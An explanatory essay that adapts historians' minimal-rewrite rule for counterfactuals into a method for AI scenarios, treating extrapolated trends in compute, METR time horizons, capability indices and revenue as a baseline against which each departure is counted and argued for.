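# Trend extrapolation as a baseline for AI scenarios: counting departures and finding unstated trend breaks

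## The minimal-rewrite rule and its forward-looking counterpart

An AI scenario describes how artificial intelligence might develop over the coming years, usually as a dated sequence of events with figures. Some of the figures come from trend extrapolation, in which the author measures how a quantity has grown and projects the same pattern forward. Others come from the author's judgement that a trend will speed up, stall or change course. Readers often cannot tell which are which. A scenario in which AI transforms the economy within five years may require only that present growth continue, or it may require several accelerations that its author never mentions.

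Historians and political scientists who write about events that never happened have a similar difficulty. A counterfactual has an antecedent, which is the imagined change to the past, and a consequent, which is what the author thinks would have followed. Nobody can check the consequent against a record, so much of the debate is about which antecedents an author may use. Under the widely cited minimal-rewrite rule, an imagined alternative should change as little of the known past as possible.

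### Where the rule comes from

Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, credits the idea to the sociologist Max Weber. On Lebow's account, Weber wanted few changes because people's behaviour becomes harder to predict the more an author disturbs their values, goals and circumstances. The basic procedure in Weber's 1905 essay on the subject is to imagine one or a few causes altered and then ask whether one would still expect the same outcome. Reiss (2009), in *Counterfactuals, Thought Experiments and Singular Causal Analysis in History*, points out that Weber doesn't say how the historian should remove the cause from history.

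The rule in its present wording comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin, who in 1996 published six criteria for judging counterfactual arguments. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, goes through them in order:

1. Clarity: the author says exactly what changes and what is supposed to follow.
2. Logical consistency, or "cotenability": the principles that link the change to its result fit with each other and with the change itself.
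3. Historical consistency, which is the minimal-rewrite rule: the change alters as few well-established facts as possible.
4. Theoretical consistency: the linking principles agree with established theory.
5. Statistical consistency: they agree with established statistical findings.
6. Projectability: they have further implications that someone can test against other evidence.

The third criterion excludes a Napoleon who has missiles, to use Virmajoki's example. It also helps an author choose between more plausible counterfactuals. Lebow imagines someone who wants to know how much Ronald Reagan contributed to the end of the Cold War, and so needs a history without President Reagan. One way is to have John Hinckley's bullet, which wounded Reagan in 1981, lodge a few millimetres closer to a vital organ. Another is to invent a chain of events that makes Reagan lose the 1980 election. The bullet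 is better because it changes nothing before the shooting.

In practice, historians try to get the change they want with as few other changes as possible, and sometimes they find no acceptable way to do it. Reiss describes how Yuen Foong Khong considered what would have happened if Britain had confronted Hitler at Munich in 1938. Making Neville Chamberlain a hawk would have required too many other changes, so Khong imagined a different prime minister. Anthony Eden, Duff Cooper and Winston Churchill were all known hawks, and each could conceivably have held the office. Lebow and Janice Gross Stein rejected the question of what would have happened if John F. Kennedy had shown more resolve before the Cuban missile crisis, because Kennedy had no reason to suspect that missiles were coming and elections were still months away. To give him a motive, an author would have to move the elections or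 change what he could have known.

In *Counterfactual History & The Minimal Rewrite Rule*, Zhao suggests that small changes make for better arguments because their effects are easier to isolate. Some outcomes are the product of many earlier events that together made them close to inevitable. To remove such an outcome, an author has to change those events too, and then nobody can trace the effect of the one change. Keeping rewrites small steers authors towards parts of history where one thing can vary while the rest stays the same. Zhao offers this as a hypothesis to check case by case.

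### America without railways

The most debated example is *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), by the economic historian Robert Fogel. Many historians had treated railways as the key to America's industrial take-off. Fogel asked how much smaller the economy would have been without them.

In *Railroads in American Economic Growth*, an article of 1962, Fogel wrote that the victory of railways over canals and rivers in the contest for freight was "beyond dispute". He wanted to know how much worse the next best option would have been. Chicago Booth's *What If Railroads Didn't Change the World?* explains that Fogel simulated the canals Americans would have dug without railways, and worked out what transport would then have cost. An account in National Review adds that 76 percent of the farmland of 1890 lay within forty miles of a waterway, counting canals that had fallen out of use.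 Nearly all the rest was in Illinois, Iowa, Nebraska and Kansas. He found that railways accounted for at most 5 percent of national output in 1890, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Railroad Redux*.

Fogel also suggested that without railways, cars and trucks would probably have arrived much sooner. In a passage that Virmajoki quotes, Tetlock and Belkin summarize the social theorist Jon Elster's objection by asking why a theory of innovation that implies cars fifty years earlier would not also imply railways. An America able to build motor vehicles in the mid-nineteenth century could almost certainly have built locomotives. To keep railways out, Fogel would have had to add something that stopped people from putting engines on rails, and then explain that obstacle too. Removing railways from history therefore requires several other changes.

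Commentators classify the objection differently. Lebow, like Tetlock and Belkin, treats it as a charge of logical inconsistency. Zhao treats it as an application of the minimal-rewrite rule, since Elster held that some functional equivalent of the railway would have appeared anyway. The two readings are related because an author can usually reconcile clashing assumptions by changing more of the past, so a clash is often a sign of rewrites that the author has not declared.

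It is unclear how much Elster's objection damaged Fogel's argument. Tetlock and Belkin themselves said that Elster had not shown Fogel to be wrong, and the canal calculation does not obviously depend on the car having been invented earlier. *Counterfactuals and the new economic history* (1980), a reply to Elster in the journal *Inquiry*, found little disagreement in principle between him and many of the economic historians. The historian Richard Evans, usually a severe critic of counterfactuals, reads Fogel as having removed the railways' contribution from a statistical model, without claiming that Americans might really have gone without them.

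Virmajoki (2024), in *On the Function and Nature of Historical Counterfactuals. Clarifying Confusions*, takes this defence much further. Virmajoki argues that an author asking what difference something made can stipulate the change and trace what follows, however unlikely the change was. That seems right for Fogel's 5 percent, which measures a contribution. But it doesn't help an author who wants readers to believe that the alternative could have happened, and most scenarios of the future depend on that belief.

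The word "minimal" is a vaguer part of the rule. Zhao observes that the rule, as historians state it, leaves open which facts should change least. One of Zhao's examples is *Darwin Deleted* (2013), in which Peter Bowler imagines the nineteenth century without Charles Darwin and gives natural selection a much smaller place in it. Robert Richards objected that some other naturalist, such as Alfred Russel Wallace, would probably have arrived at a very similar theory. That objection rests on facts about particular people, whereas Elster's rests on a generalisation about how technology develops. An author could keep closely to one kind of fact and disregard the other. Counting the changes does not solve this problem either. Lebow holds that their nature matters more than their number, and that several small realistic changes can be more plausible than a single unrealistic one.

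### The rule turned forward

The future contains no well-established facts for an author to leave alone. The nearest substitute is the set of trends already under way, and the forward version of the rule puts them where the historian puts the known past:

A scenario writer uses extrapolated trends in compute, capabilities and adoption as a fixed baseline. The writer counts every departure from this baseline in the scenario's numbers or events, states each one openly, and argues for it.

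This rule is a proposal assembled from existing practice, and nobody appears to have published it in full. The idea of changing as little as possible comes from Weber and from Tetlock and Belkin, whose first criterion also requires authors to say exactly what they are altering. The practice of starting from an extrapolated trend comes from forecasters and AI scenario writers.

The forward rule closes the gap that Zhao found only by stipulating that the measured trends are what should change least. Lebow quotes the political scientist Steven Weber (no relation to the rule's supposed founder) on James Fearon's stricter demand that a counterfactual's cause be close to its effect. Steven Weber complained that this demand rewards the "psychologically easy and comfortable task" of varying only the factors that scholars already think they understand. A baseline of trends is open to the same complaint,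 since it leaves out developments that nobody has measured. The rule should therefore not penalise departures as such. A scenario with six departures, each supported by an argument, may well be better than one that states a single departure but depends on five more.

Elster's question also applies to scenarios about the future. Suppose a chip shortage limits computing power, but AI still improves on schedule because the shortage spurs researchers to find better algorithms. A reader could ask why none of that ingenuity goes into relieving the shortage. The scenario's author may have an answer, but the forward rule requires it to appear in the text.

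### Trends and breaks in numbers

A trend is a pattern of change in a measured quantity that persists through short-run ups and downs. Many of the quantities that matter in AI grow exponentially, which means that they multiply by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The doubling time is how long such a quantity takes to double. If it starts at Q₀ and its doubling time is T, then after a time t it has reached

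Q(t) = Q₀ × 2^(t/T).

People usually plot growth of this kind on a logarithmic scale, where multiplying by a given number always covers the same distance up the axis. The step from 1,000 to 2,000 is as tall as the step from 8,000 to 16,000. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on this scale, and a shorter doubling time makes the line steeper.

A trend break is a lasting change in a trend's level or growth rate. Virmajoki's 2020 commentary describes a culture of bacteria that starts with 1,000 cells and doubles every hour. Virmajoki asks what would have followed if there had been 8,000 cells when there were actually 4,000. The table extends that example and adds a second kind of break, in which the doubling time falls to half an hour from hour 2 onwards.

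| Hour | Baseline | Jump in level at hour 2 | Faster growth from hour 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| 4 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |

On a logarithmic chart, the jump raises the line by one doubling, and the line then stays parallel to the baseline, an hour ahead. Faster growth makes the line steeper, so the gap widens by one doubling every hour. The two broken trends show the same number at hour 3, so one count isn't enough to tell which break has occurred. A count of 4,300 at hour 2, followed by 8,000 at hour 3, would be noise rather than a break. If each doubling took less time than the last (an hour, then fifty minutes, then forty), the growth would be superexponential, and the line would curve upwards even on the logarithmic scale.

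Virmajoki used the bacteria to show that a counterfactual can be impossible and still easy to follow. A culture that doubles hourly from 1,000 cells has 4,000 at hour 2, so it cannot have 8,000, yet anyone can see that 16,000 would come after 8,000. Similarly, the arithmetic after a jump in a scenario may be flawless without explaining how the jump happened. A break that a scenario needs, but that its author neither announces nor argues for, is an unstated trend break.

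### What the trends measure

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that chips perform to train a model. Effective compute is that number multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the operations, effective compute doubles without any new chips.

Capability is harder to put on one axis. The evaluation group METR tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes at a stated success rate, either 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes people. A 50% time horizon of four hours means the AI succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours, not that the AI works for four hours. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Its trend is stated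 in points per year, because the scale is arbitrary and doubling a score has no meaning. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. A base model is a language model after the first stage of training, before its developers turn it into an assistant.

Adoption is usually measured by annualised revenue or number of users. Annualised revenue is a company's sales over a short recent period scaled up to a year, so $1 billion in one month becomes $12 billion. The number of users is how many people use a product at least once in a given week or month. Weekly and monthly counts are not interchangeable, because a scenario that switches from weekly to monthly can show growth even when usage hasn't changed.

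Two questions remain about the forward rule. The first is whether a rule designed for past events also works for the future, where the baseline is itself a forecast. The second is how a reader can use a scenario's own figures to find a trend break that its author has not stated.

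## What carries over from the past to the future

Several scholars treat counterfactual history and scenario writing as a single practice. The historian David Staley argued in 2002 that the strategies people use to track alternative histories also work for alternative futures. Steven Weber had linked the two in "Counterfactuals, Past and Future", a chapter in the 1996 volume where Tetlock and Belkin set out their criteria. In the 2000 article *God Gave Physics the Easy Problems*, Steven Bernstein, Lebow, Stein and Weber urged political scientists to write scenarios instead of point predictions. In their method, whatever the analyst is fairly sure of stays the same in every scenario, and the main uncertainties vary. That resembles a fixed baseline with departures, although the fixed part need not be an extrapolated trend.

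*Looking backward to the future* (Bendor, Eriksson and Pargman, 2021) pairs forecasting with "recasting", in which people look to the past to imagine how the present might have been different. The paper calls the two activities symmetrical because both start from a "what if?" question, but they can still need different tests for their answers. The minimal-rewrite rule is a test of plausibility, and the paper largely leaves it to historians to say which alternatives are more plausible. Whether the rule carries over to the future depends on what it does for historians.

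### What the rule does for historians and for scenario writers

A historian who changes little about the past can check most of the story against documents. *Theoretical-Structural Taxonomies in History and Future* (2020), a University of Turku blog post by Virmajoki, explains why. A diary entry about a heavy bombardment is evidence of the bombardment only if the bombardment caused someone to write it. A past event usually leaves many such traces, which historians can compare. Some sources describe the event directly, so historians can use them as fixed points for interpreting the rest.

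Future events have left no traces yet, so a scenario writer can check a baseline only up to the latest measurement. After that, the writer can only ask whether the causes of past growth will persist. Studying possible futures therefore differs greatly in practice from studying counterfactual histories, though Virmajoki may be right that the two don't differ in principle, since both require going beyond direct evidence. The rule ties a historian's argument to a record of the whole period before the change, whereas a scenario writer has evidence for only the early part of a baseline that runs to 2030.

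Small changes also make it easier to isolate a cause, as Zhao suggested, and this advantage carries over well to scenarios about the future. If an author writes two versions of a scenario that differ only in their assumption about chip exports, the difference between their outcomes is the effect the author expects the exports to have. The comparison works even if the shared assumptions don't come true, although different ones might make the effect larger or smaller.

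Historians also value the rule because it restrains wishful thinking. It kept Khong, for example, from simply making Chamberlain a hawk. A baseline restrains scenario writers similarly, since an author who hopes for or fears rapid progress has to explain where the acceleration comes from. But wishes can also influence the baseline. *What we got wrong*, a review of past forecasts by the EU's security studies institute (EUISS), cites the belief that China would eventually democratise. The institute classes this as status quo bias and links it to the hopes of the Arab Spring. It also notes that futurists failed to anticipate women's role in the labour force, perhaps partly because most futurists were men. Wishes distort measured series less easily than general expectations, but an author still chooses which series to extend.

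### Can scenario writers borrow a test of plausibility?

Some plausibility test seems necessary. Hopster, writing about future changes in moral values, argues that possibilities with no serious chance of coming true only distract futurists. Hopster adds that there has been little work on what the test should be.

Staley took one test from the historian Niall Ferguson, who held that an alternative is plausible only if people at the time demonstrably considered it. In *Counterfactual histories and possible futures* (University of Turku, 2020), Virmajoki rejects this test for both past and future. At the end of the nineteenth century, people expected physics to improve piece by piece and did not consider a fundamental change plausible, but one happened. What people consider possible is therefore a poor guide to what is possible.

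One could repair the test by counting only the views of people who had thought carefully. But to identify those people, a historian would already need to know what careful thinking about alternatives looks like, which is what scenario writers had hoped to learn from historians. Historians also have hindsight, so they know what Soviet leaders were thinking during the Cuban missile crisis, which Kennedy did not know.

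*Limits of conceivability in the study of the future* (Virmajoki, 2022) adds a more general worry, that every list of scenarios may omit important futures because nobody has thought of them yet. Virmajoki draws on the philosopher Kyle Stanford's work on the history of science. As physics passed from Aristotle to Descartes to Newton and beyond, the evidence for each theory supported its successors equally well, but nobody had thought of those successors yet. Virmajoki also cites Paul Raskin and Rob Swart's warning about "continuity bias" in global scenarios, which tend to cover only futures that unfold gradually from present trends. This is a further reason not to treat a short list of departures as a mark of quality.

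### Why few departures do not make a scenario probable

*The Critical Role of History in Scenario Thinking* (Bradfield, Derbyshire and Wright, 2016) quotes the philosopher Robert Brumbaugh's remark that "there are no past possibilities, and no future facts". Historians argue about why Reagan won in 1980, but they all agree that he did. Two forecasters can draw different trend lines through the same data, and both lines are conjectures. A scenario that departs from its baseline replaces one conjecture with another, which may be better supported.

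Another difference is that everyone knows a historian's counterfactual is false, while a departure in a scenario may come true. A historian can imagine that Hinckley's bullet killed Reagan to make an argument about the Cold War, without anyone having to believe that it did. Historians make no mistake by leaving an established fact alone, but a scenario writer can be badly wrong by assuming that a trend will continue, so staying on the baseline sometimes needs its own defence.

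A historian normally changes one moment, keeps everything before it and lets everything after it follow from the change. The minimal-rewrite rule restricts the change but not its consequences, which are expected to diverge from what really happened. A scenario's author can make changes at several points, for example by slowing chip production in 2028, speeding up algorithms in 2029 and having governments step in a year later. The trends also run through the whole story, so the forward rule applies to the consequences as well as to the starting point. If a chip shortage in 2028 slows adoption in 2030, the slower adoption is also a departure from the baseline, but it may need no justification beyond the shortage.

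A small calculation shows how these differences affect probability. Suppose that a baseline contains twelve trends, that each has a 90 percent chance of staying on course for five years, and that they break independently of each other. The chance that all twelve hold is

0.9¹² ≈ 0.28.

If twelve trends each have an independent 10 percent chance of breaking, a scenario in which one named trend breaks and the other eleven hold has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9¹¹, or about 3 percent. The scenario in which all twelve hold is nine times as likely, at about 28 percent, but it still has a 72 percent chance of being wrong.

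Now suppose that one of the twelve trends has only a 30 percent chance of continuing, perhaps because it is close to a physical limit. A scenario in which it breaks is more than twice as likely as an otherwise identical one in which it continues (0.7 against 0.3), despite having one more departure. Real trends are not independent, since a chip shortage could slow several at once, and that would change the percentages. But in general, adding a departure makes a scenario less likely only if, given the rest of the scenario, the trend is more likely to continue than to break in the way the author describes, so you can't judge a scenario's probability well from the number of departures alone.

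### Gilman's objection

In *Thinking Historically about the Future*, the historian Nils Gilman (2026) objects to predicting the future from trends. Gilman argues that history is "not merely a series of trend-lines" but an interaction of structure (slow forces such as demography and technology), agency (what people and institutions choose to do) and contingency (accidents). Historians know how things turned out, so the result often looks inevitable to them, and futurists then assume that what can be explained afterwards could have been extrapolated beforehand. Gilman's cautionary example is modernization theory, whose American proponents in the 1950s and 1960s identified the forces they thought had made the West modern and expected the same forces to lead every other country to the same outcome.

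COVID-19 is Gilman's example of contingency. The virus appeared in late 2019, just as Donald Trump was seeking re-election and after decades of work had brought mRNA vaccines close to readiness. Its consequences depended on this coincidence.

A defender of the forward rule can answer part of this by treating choices and accidents as departures and using the baseline only for structure. Gilman's method also begins with a rigorous assessment of structural forces, then uses scenarios to explore how agency and contingency might interact with them. But the pandemic is a difficult case for anyone who only lists departures, because the entry "a new virus spreads in 2020" would be the same whether or not vaccine technology was ready, and the outcomes would be very different. An author who records a departure should therefore also say which trends it interacts with and what state they are in by then.

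The way historians work supports Gilman's point. Bradfield and colleagues cite Eric Hobsbawm's observation that forecasters assume all other things stay equal, whereas historians concentrate on the departures, the things that did not stay equal.

Gilman also draws on the writer Stewart Brand, who holds that a scenario has to seem plausible today to be useful, but that the future may turn out to be one nobody would have found plausible. A scenario that stays close to the baseline can seem plausible and still miss what happens.

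### The surprise-free projection

All these objections are strongest when an author offers the baseline as a prediction. An author can instead adopt it by convention, as a fixed reference for measuring everything else. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute did something close to this in *The Year 2000* (1967), which Muehlhauser (2017) ranks among the most famous and respected works of professional futurism.

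Kahn and Wiener summarised their approach in *Toward the Year 2000*, a 1967 issue of the journal *Daedalus*. They listed thirteen long-term trends, including economic growth, urbanisation and the accumulation of scientific knowledge, and projected variables such as population and national product. They selected extrapolations that grew continuously out of the world of the 1960s and matched expectations at the time. They called the resulting projection "surprise-free", meaning that it seemed less surprising than any other specific possibility.

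They did not expect it to come true. It would be "very surprising", they wrote, if any period of thirty-three years passed without many political and technological surprises. The two statements are compatible because, as the twelve-trend calculation shows, the most likely single scenario can still be unlikely. To test the idea, they considered what people in 1900 or 1933 might have projected for the following third of a century. They concluded that probably nobody would have foreseen most of what happened, including two world wars, the Great Depression and the fall of five major dynasties.

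They suggested that sceptical readers might find the projection useful chiefly as a "norm for comparison and disagreement". They used it this way themselves, building from it a "standard world" and then eight variations, some more integrated, some more inward-looking and some in greater disarray. They also listed the kinds of event they left out, such as war, revolution, depression and a Chinese economy growing at 10 percent a year. China grew at nearly that rate from the late 1970s. Their standard world for 2000 still contained a Soviet Union, with 350 million people. These were large errors for a forecast, but a reader in 1967 could see exactly which assumptions would have to fail for the projection to be wrong.

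The surprise-free projection was a less transparent baseline than a plain extrapolation, though, because it already contained Kahn and Wiener's adjustments. They distinguished it from the economist's "naïve projection", which simply continues current tendencies, because theirs included whatever evidence and theory affected current expectations. The naïve figure for world population in 2000 was about 7.2 billion, and theirs was 6.4 billion. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so their judgement improved the forecast. Under the forward rule, however, they would have recorded the difference of 800 million as a departure from the plain extrapolation and given a reason for it.

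Daniel Bell, the sociologist who chaired the commission behind the *Daedalus* issue, favoured the plainer kind of baseline. He said that colleagues on an earlier forecasting project had come to distrust extrapolation "for anything but the barest kind of baseline".

### How the US government uses baselines

The US government has a more formal version of the same convention. Its budget offices estimate the cost of a proposal by comparing it with a baseline in which the proposal doesn't pass. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes these estimates for Congress, projected in February 2026 that federal debt would reach 120 percent of national output in 2036. Its baseline assumes that tax and spending laws generally stay the same (CBO 2026). Congress is unlikely to leave them unchanged for ten years, but the baseline is still useful because everyone can measure proposals against it.

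*Current Services Estimates*, the White House Office of Management and Budget's chapter on baselines in the President's budget for 2027, also says that a baseline is "not a prediction" of how the budget process will end. Parts of the baseline follow mechanical rules that deliberately depart from current law. Congress funds many programmes one year at a time, so under a literal reading of the law they would shut down once their money ran out. The baseline instead carries this year's funding forward and adjusts it for inflation.

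OMB gives up some realism to make its baseline easier to compare with the President's plan. It assumes the same economic growth in both, projected as if Congress had enacted the plan, so the baseline combines existing policy with an economy shaped by new policy. OMB concedes that separate economic projections would be reasonable, but they would make it hard to distinguish the effects of the proposals from the effects of different economic assumptions. Someone writing an AI scenario could likewise keep every assumption the same in the baseline and the scenario, except for the stated departures and their consequences.

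### One tax bill, two baselines

In 2025 Congress showed how much can depend on the choice of baseline when it considered the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which would extend expiring tax cuts that Donald Trump had signed in 2017. Extending the cuts adds to the deficit under a current-law baseline, which assumes they end on schedule, but costs nothing under a current-policy baseline, which assumes they continue. A 1985 law sets out the assumptions the Congressional Budget Office normally has to use, but the chairman of the Senate Budget Committee adjusted the Senate's baseline to reflect current tax policy.

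In *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025), a letter to Senator Jeff Merkley, CBO estimated that the bill's tax section would raise deficits over 2025–2034 by nearly $3.5 trillion relative to the agency's usual baseline but reduce them by $0.3 trillion relative to the Senate's.

The whole bill showed the same pattern. CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of an Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2025) gives the Senate's version of the score, and *The Senate OBBBA in Charts*, from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, shows it alongside the current-law figure. The Washington Examiner's *CBO says ‘big, beautiful bill’ will add $3.4 trillion to deficits* gives both scores for the law as Trump signed it.

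| What CBO scored | Change in deficits, current law | Change in deficits, current policy | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tax section of the Senate bill | up nearly $3.5 trillion | down $0.3 trillion | about $3.8 trillion |
| Whole Senate bill | up $3.3 trillion | down $508 billion | about $3.8 trillion |
| Law as enacted | up $3.4 trillion | down $366 billion | about $3.8 trillion |

The gap is almost the same in every row because it is roughly the cost of the extensions, which the current-policy baseline already included. The choice of baseline did not change how much tax anyone would pay.

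Critics called the Senate's approach a gimmick. Reason magazine compared it to claiming that next month's rent costs nothing because it is the same as this month's, and then spending the whole monthly budget on other things. OMB director Russ Vought instead accused fiscal watchdogs of misleading the public by failing to assume that current tax law would continue, in a post quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation.

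Vought had some basis for this, because even the statutory baseline is not purely current law. OMB's chapter lists excise taxes that the baseline extends past their expiry dates, along with older spending programmes that cost more than $50 million a year. But the current-policy approach was applied inconsistently. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Senate-Passed Reconciliation Bill Budget, Economic, and Distributional Effects* (2025) points out that the official estimates measured some changes against current law and others against current policy. For example, the new tax breaks for tips and overtime were due to end in 2028, and a future Congress that used the Senate's method again could make them permanent at no apparent cost.

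Anyone writing an AI scenario faces a similar choice. Growth in computing power continues only if companies keep raising money for new data centres, much as the tax cuts continued only if Congress renewed them. Extrapolating past growth assumes this funding will continue, so further investment doesn't count as a departure. If the baseline includes only projects that already have funding, each further round of investment is a departure that needs an argument. No law specifies which baseline an AI scenario must use. When the choice makes a large difference, an author can publish the result under both baselines, as CBO did for the tax bill.

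## Choosing the series, the period and the curve

To build a baseline for an AI scenario, an author has to choose which series of measurements to extend, which years to take the growth rate from, and what kind of curve to project. Each choice can change whether an event counts as a departure. For example, if AIs complete month-long software tasks by mid-2027, they will be roughly on schedule under METR's recent trend in time horizons and more than half a year early under its long-run trend.

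### Which series to extend

Five series are plausible baselines for what AI can do or how much people use it. They differ in what steady progress looks like and in what they leave out.

| Series | Steady progress looks like | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time horizon | A constant doubling time | Work whose success is hard to check |
| ECI | A constant number of points a year | What a point means in terms of work done |
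| Pretraining loss | A fall that gets smaller as it nears a floor | Everything developers add after the base model |
| Annualised revenue | A constant doubling time | Abilities that nobody pays for yet |
| Developer speed-up | A constant doubling time for the speed-up minus 1 | Everything except coding |

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the 2025 scenario AI 2027, built its main forecasting model on the time horizon. The group wants to predict when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, still considered the horizon trend the best single piece of evidence for predicting this. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*,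 added developer speed-up and revenue because they saw two serious weaknesses in relying on the horizon. It is unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about how much horizon growth will accelerate, which can lead to very different dates.

Developer speed-up is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. A speed-up of 1 means AI gives no help, so the forecasters extrapolate the speed-up minus 1. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speed-up of 2 at present, a speed-up of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. The speed-up minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the extrapolation reaches an Automated Coder in May 2028.

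The forecasters are more confident about the level this series must reach than they are for time horizons, but its starting value is very uncertain. A METR study found speed-ups of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, the geometric mean of Anthropic employees' answers was 4. With Kokotajlo's other estimates unchanged, a starting value of 1.2 delays the Automated Coder until about May 2029, and a starting value of 4 brings it forward to about September 2027.

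All three series gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found surprising and somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be, because in the full model each series only sets how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires, and the rest of the model is the same.

Revenue is measured in dollars, so its unit stays the same even if the benchmarks change. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had kept growing tenfold each year into the $10 billion range, doubling about every 3.6 months. But revenue also depends on prices and competitors. One company's revenue could depart from its trend because customers moved to a rival, even if what AI can do had not changed.

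Series that describe the same period of AI development can grow at different rates. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) fitted exponential trends to several of them and found that the training compute of leading models doubled every 5.3 months, the 80% time horizon every 6.8 months, and the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) every 8.9 months.

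Whether progress is "exponential" depends on the series. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units, as degrees Celsius do for warming. If every doubling of the time horizon came with the same gain in ECI points, one author could correctly describe progress as linear in ECI points and another as exponential in time horizon, and neither would have departed from the other's baseline. A scenario that includes "continued exponential progress" therefore has to name the quantity that is growing.

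Some series have also sped up when others have not. Epoch AI found acceleration in three capability metrics concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not in WeirdML V2, a benchmark on which models have no access to external tools. Software can check answers in programming and mathematics, so developers can easily train models on them with reinforcement learning, which rewards success. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to check. It also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before the first reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration on that benchmark.

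*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the new tasks, some of which are much longer and more open-ended than the old ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. For instance, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

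The gap may be larger still in everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons estimated from ECI scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A time-horizon baseline may therefore suit a scenario about coding benchmarks but be a poor guide to one about research or the wider economy.

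Adding more time-horizon benchmarks won't necessarily fix this. A critic of METR's chart, answering readers at Transformer, a publication about AI, argued that other such benchmarks share its flaws, since many rely on guesses of how long tasks take people and AI companies train their models heavily for all of them.

### How much a doubling tells you

Statisticians have re-examined the time horizon more closely than most of the alternatives. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 software tasks. METR assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated from the data how difficulty rises with length, and their model better predicted success on tasks left out of the fit.

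Nguyen and Fithian found that task difficulty hardly changes between task lengths of about 2 and 30 minutes and rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A doubling time that covers the years when the leading models were in the 2-to-30-minute range includes some easy doublings. But Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth has been exponential, and for the strongest AIs their model and METR's method give nearly the same results.

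Scenarios extend the trend to much longer tasks, where the relationship between task length and difficulty is less certain. Nguyen and Fithian, whose data covers tasks that take people at most about 30 hours, see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising steadily beyond that length. If the rise flattens again, AIs could go quickly from week-long to month-long tasks without their underlying ability improving any faster. If it steepens, the time horizon could stall while ability keeps growing.

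The human times are uncertain too. METR averages successful human attempts at each task and treats the result as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less stable:

- Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47 percent.
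- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, that could change the doubling time as well.

An error of a factor of 2.3 in the horizon is about 1.2 doublings, or roughly five months of progress at METR's recent rate. A scenario whose AIs reach a given horizon five months before the baseline has therefore not clearly departed from it. Such errors hardly affect the growth rate, so a scenario that halves the doubling time has clearly departed from the baseline.

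The horizons of recent models are especially sensitive to the method. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20 percent, with less effect on earlier ones. The 80% horizon is harder to estimate. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) explained that it fits a single two-parameter curve to each model, so the 80% figure isn't fully independent of the 50% one. An AI that improves only on very long tasks can even get a shorter 80% horizon as a result.

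In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) calculated that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. A statistician who does some work with METR replied that a similar model had produced horizons about twice as long as METR's. Moss says the correction shifts forecasts by at most about a year, because it changes the trend's level but not its slope.

### Which years to measure

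METR originally estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025. It has since revised its set of tasks, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the updated figures. The doubling time was 196 days over 2019–2025 (95 percent confidence interval: 162 to 223 days) and 131 days since 2023 (107 to 161 days).

Forecasters have also changed their estimates. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues lowered their median estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Eli Lifland). They gave three reasons: METR's revised trend was faster, new models had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024, and they had analysed the older data further.

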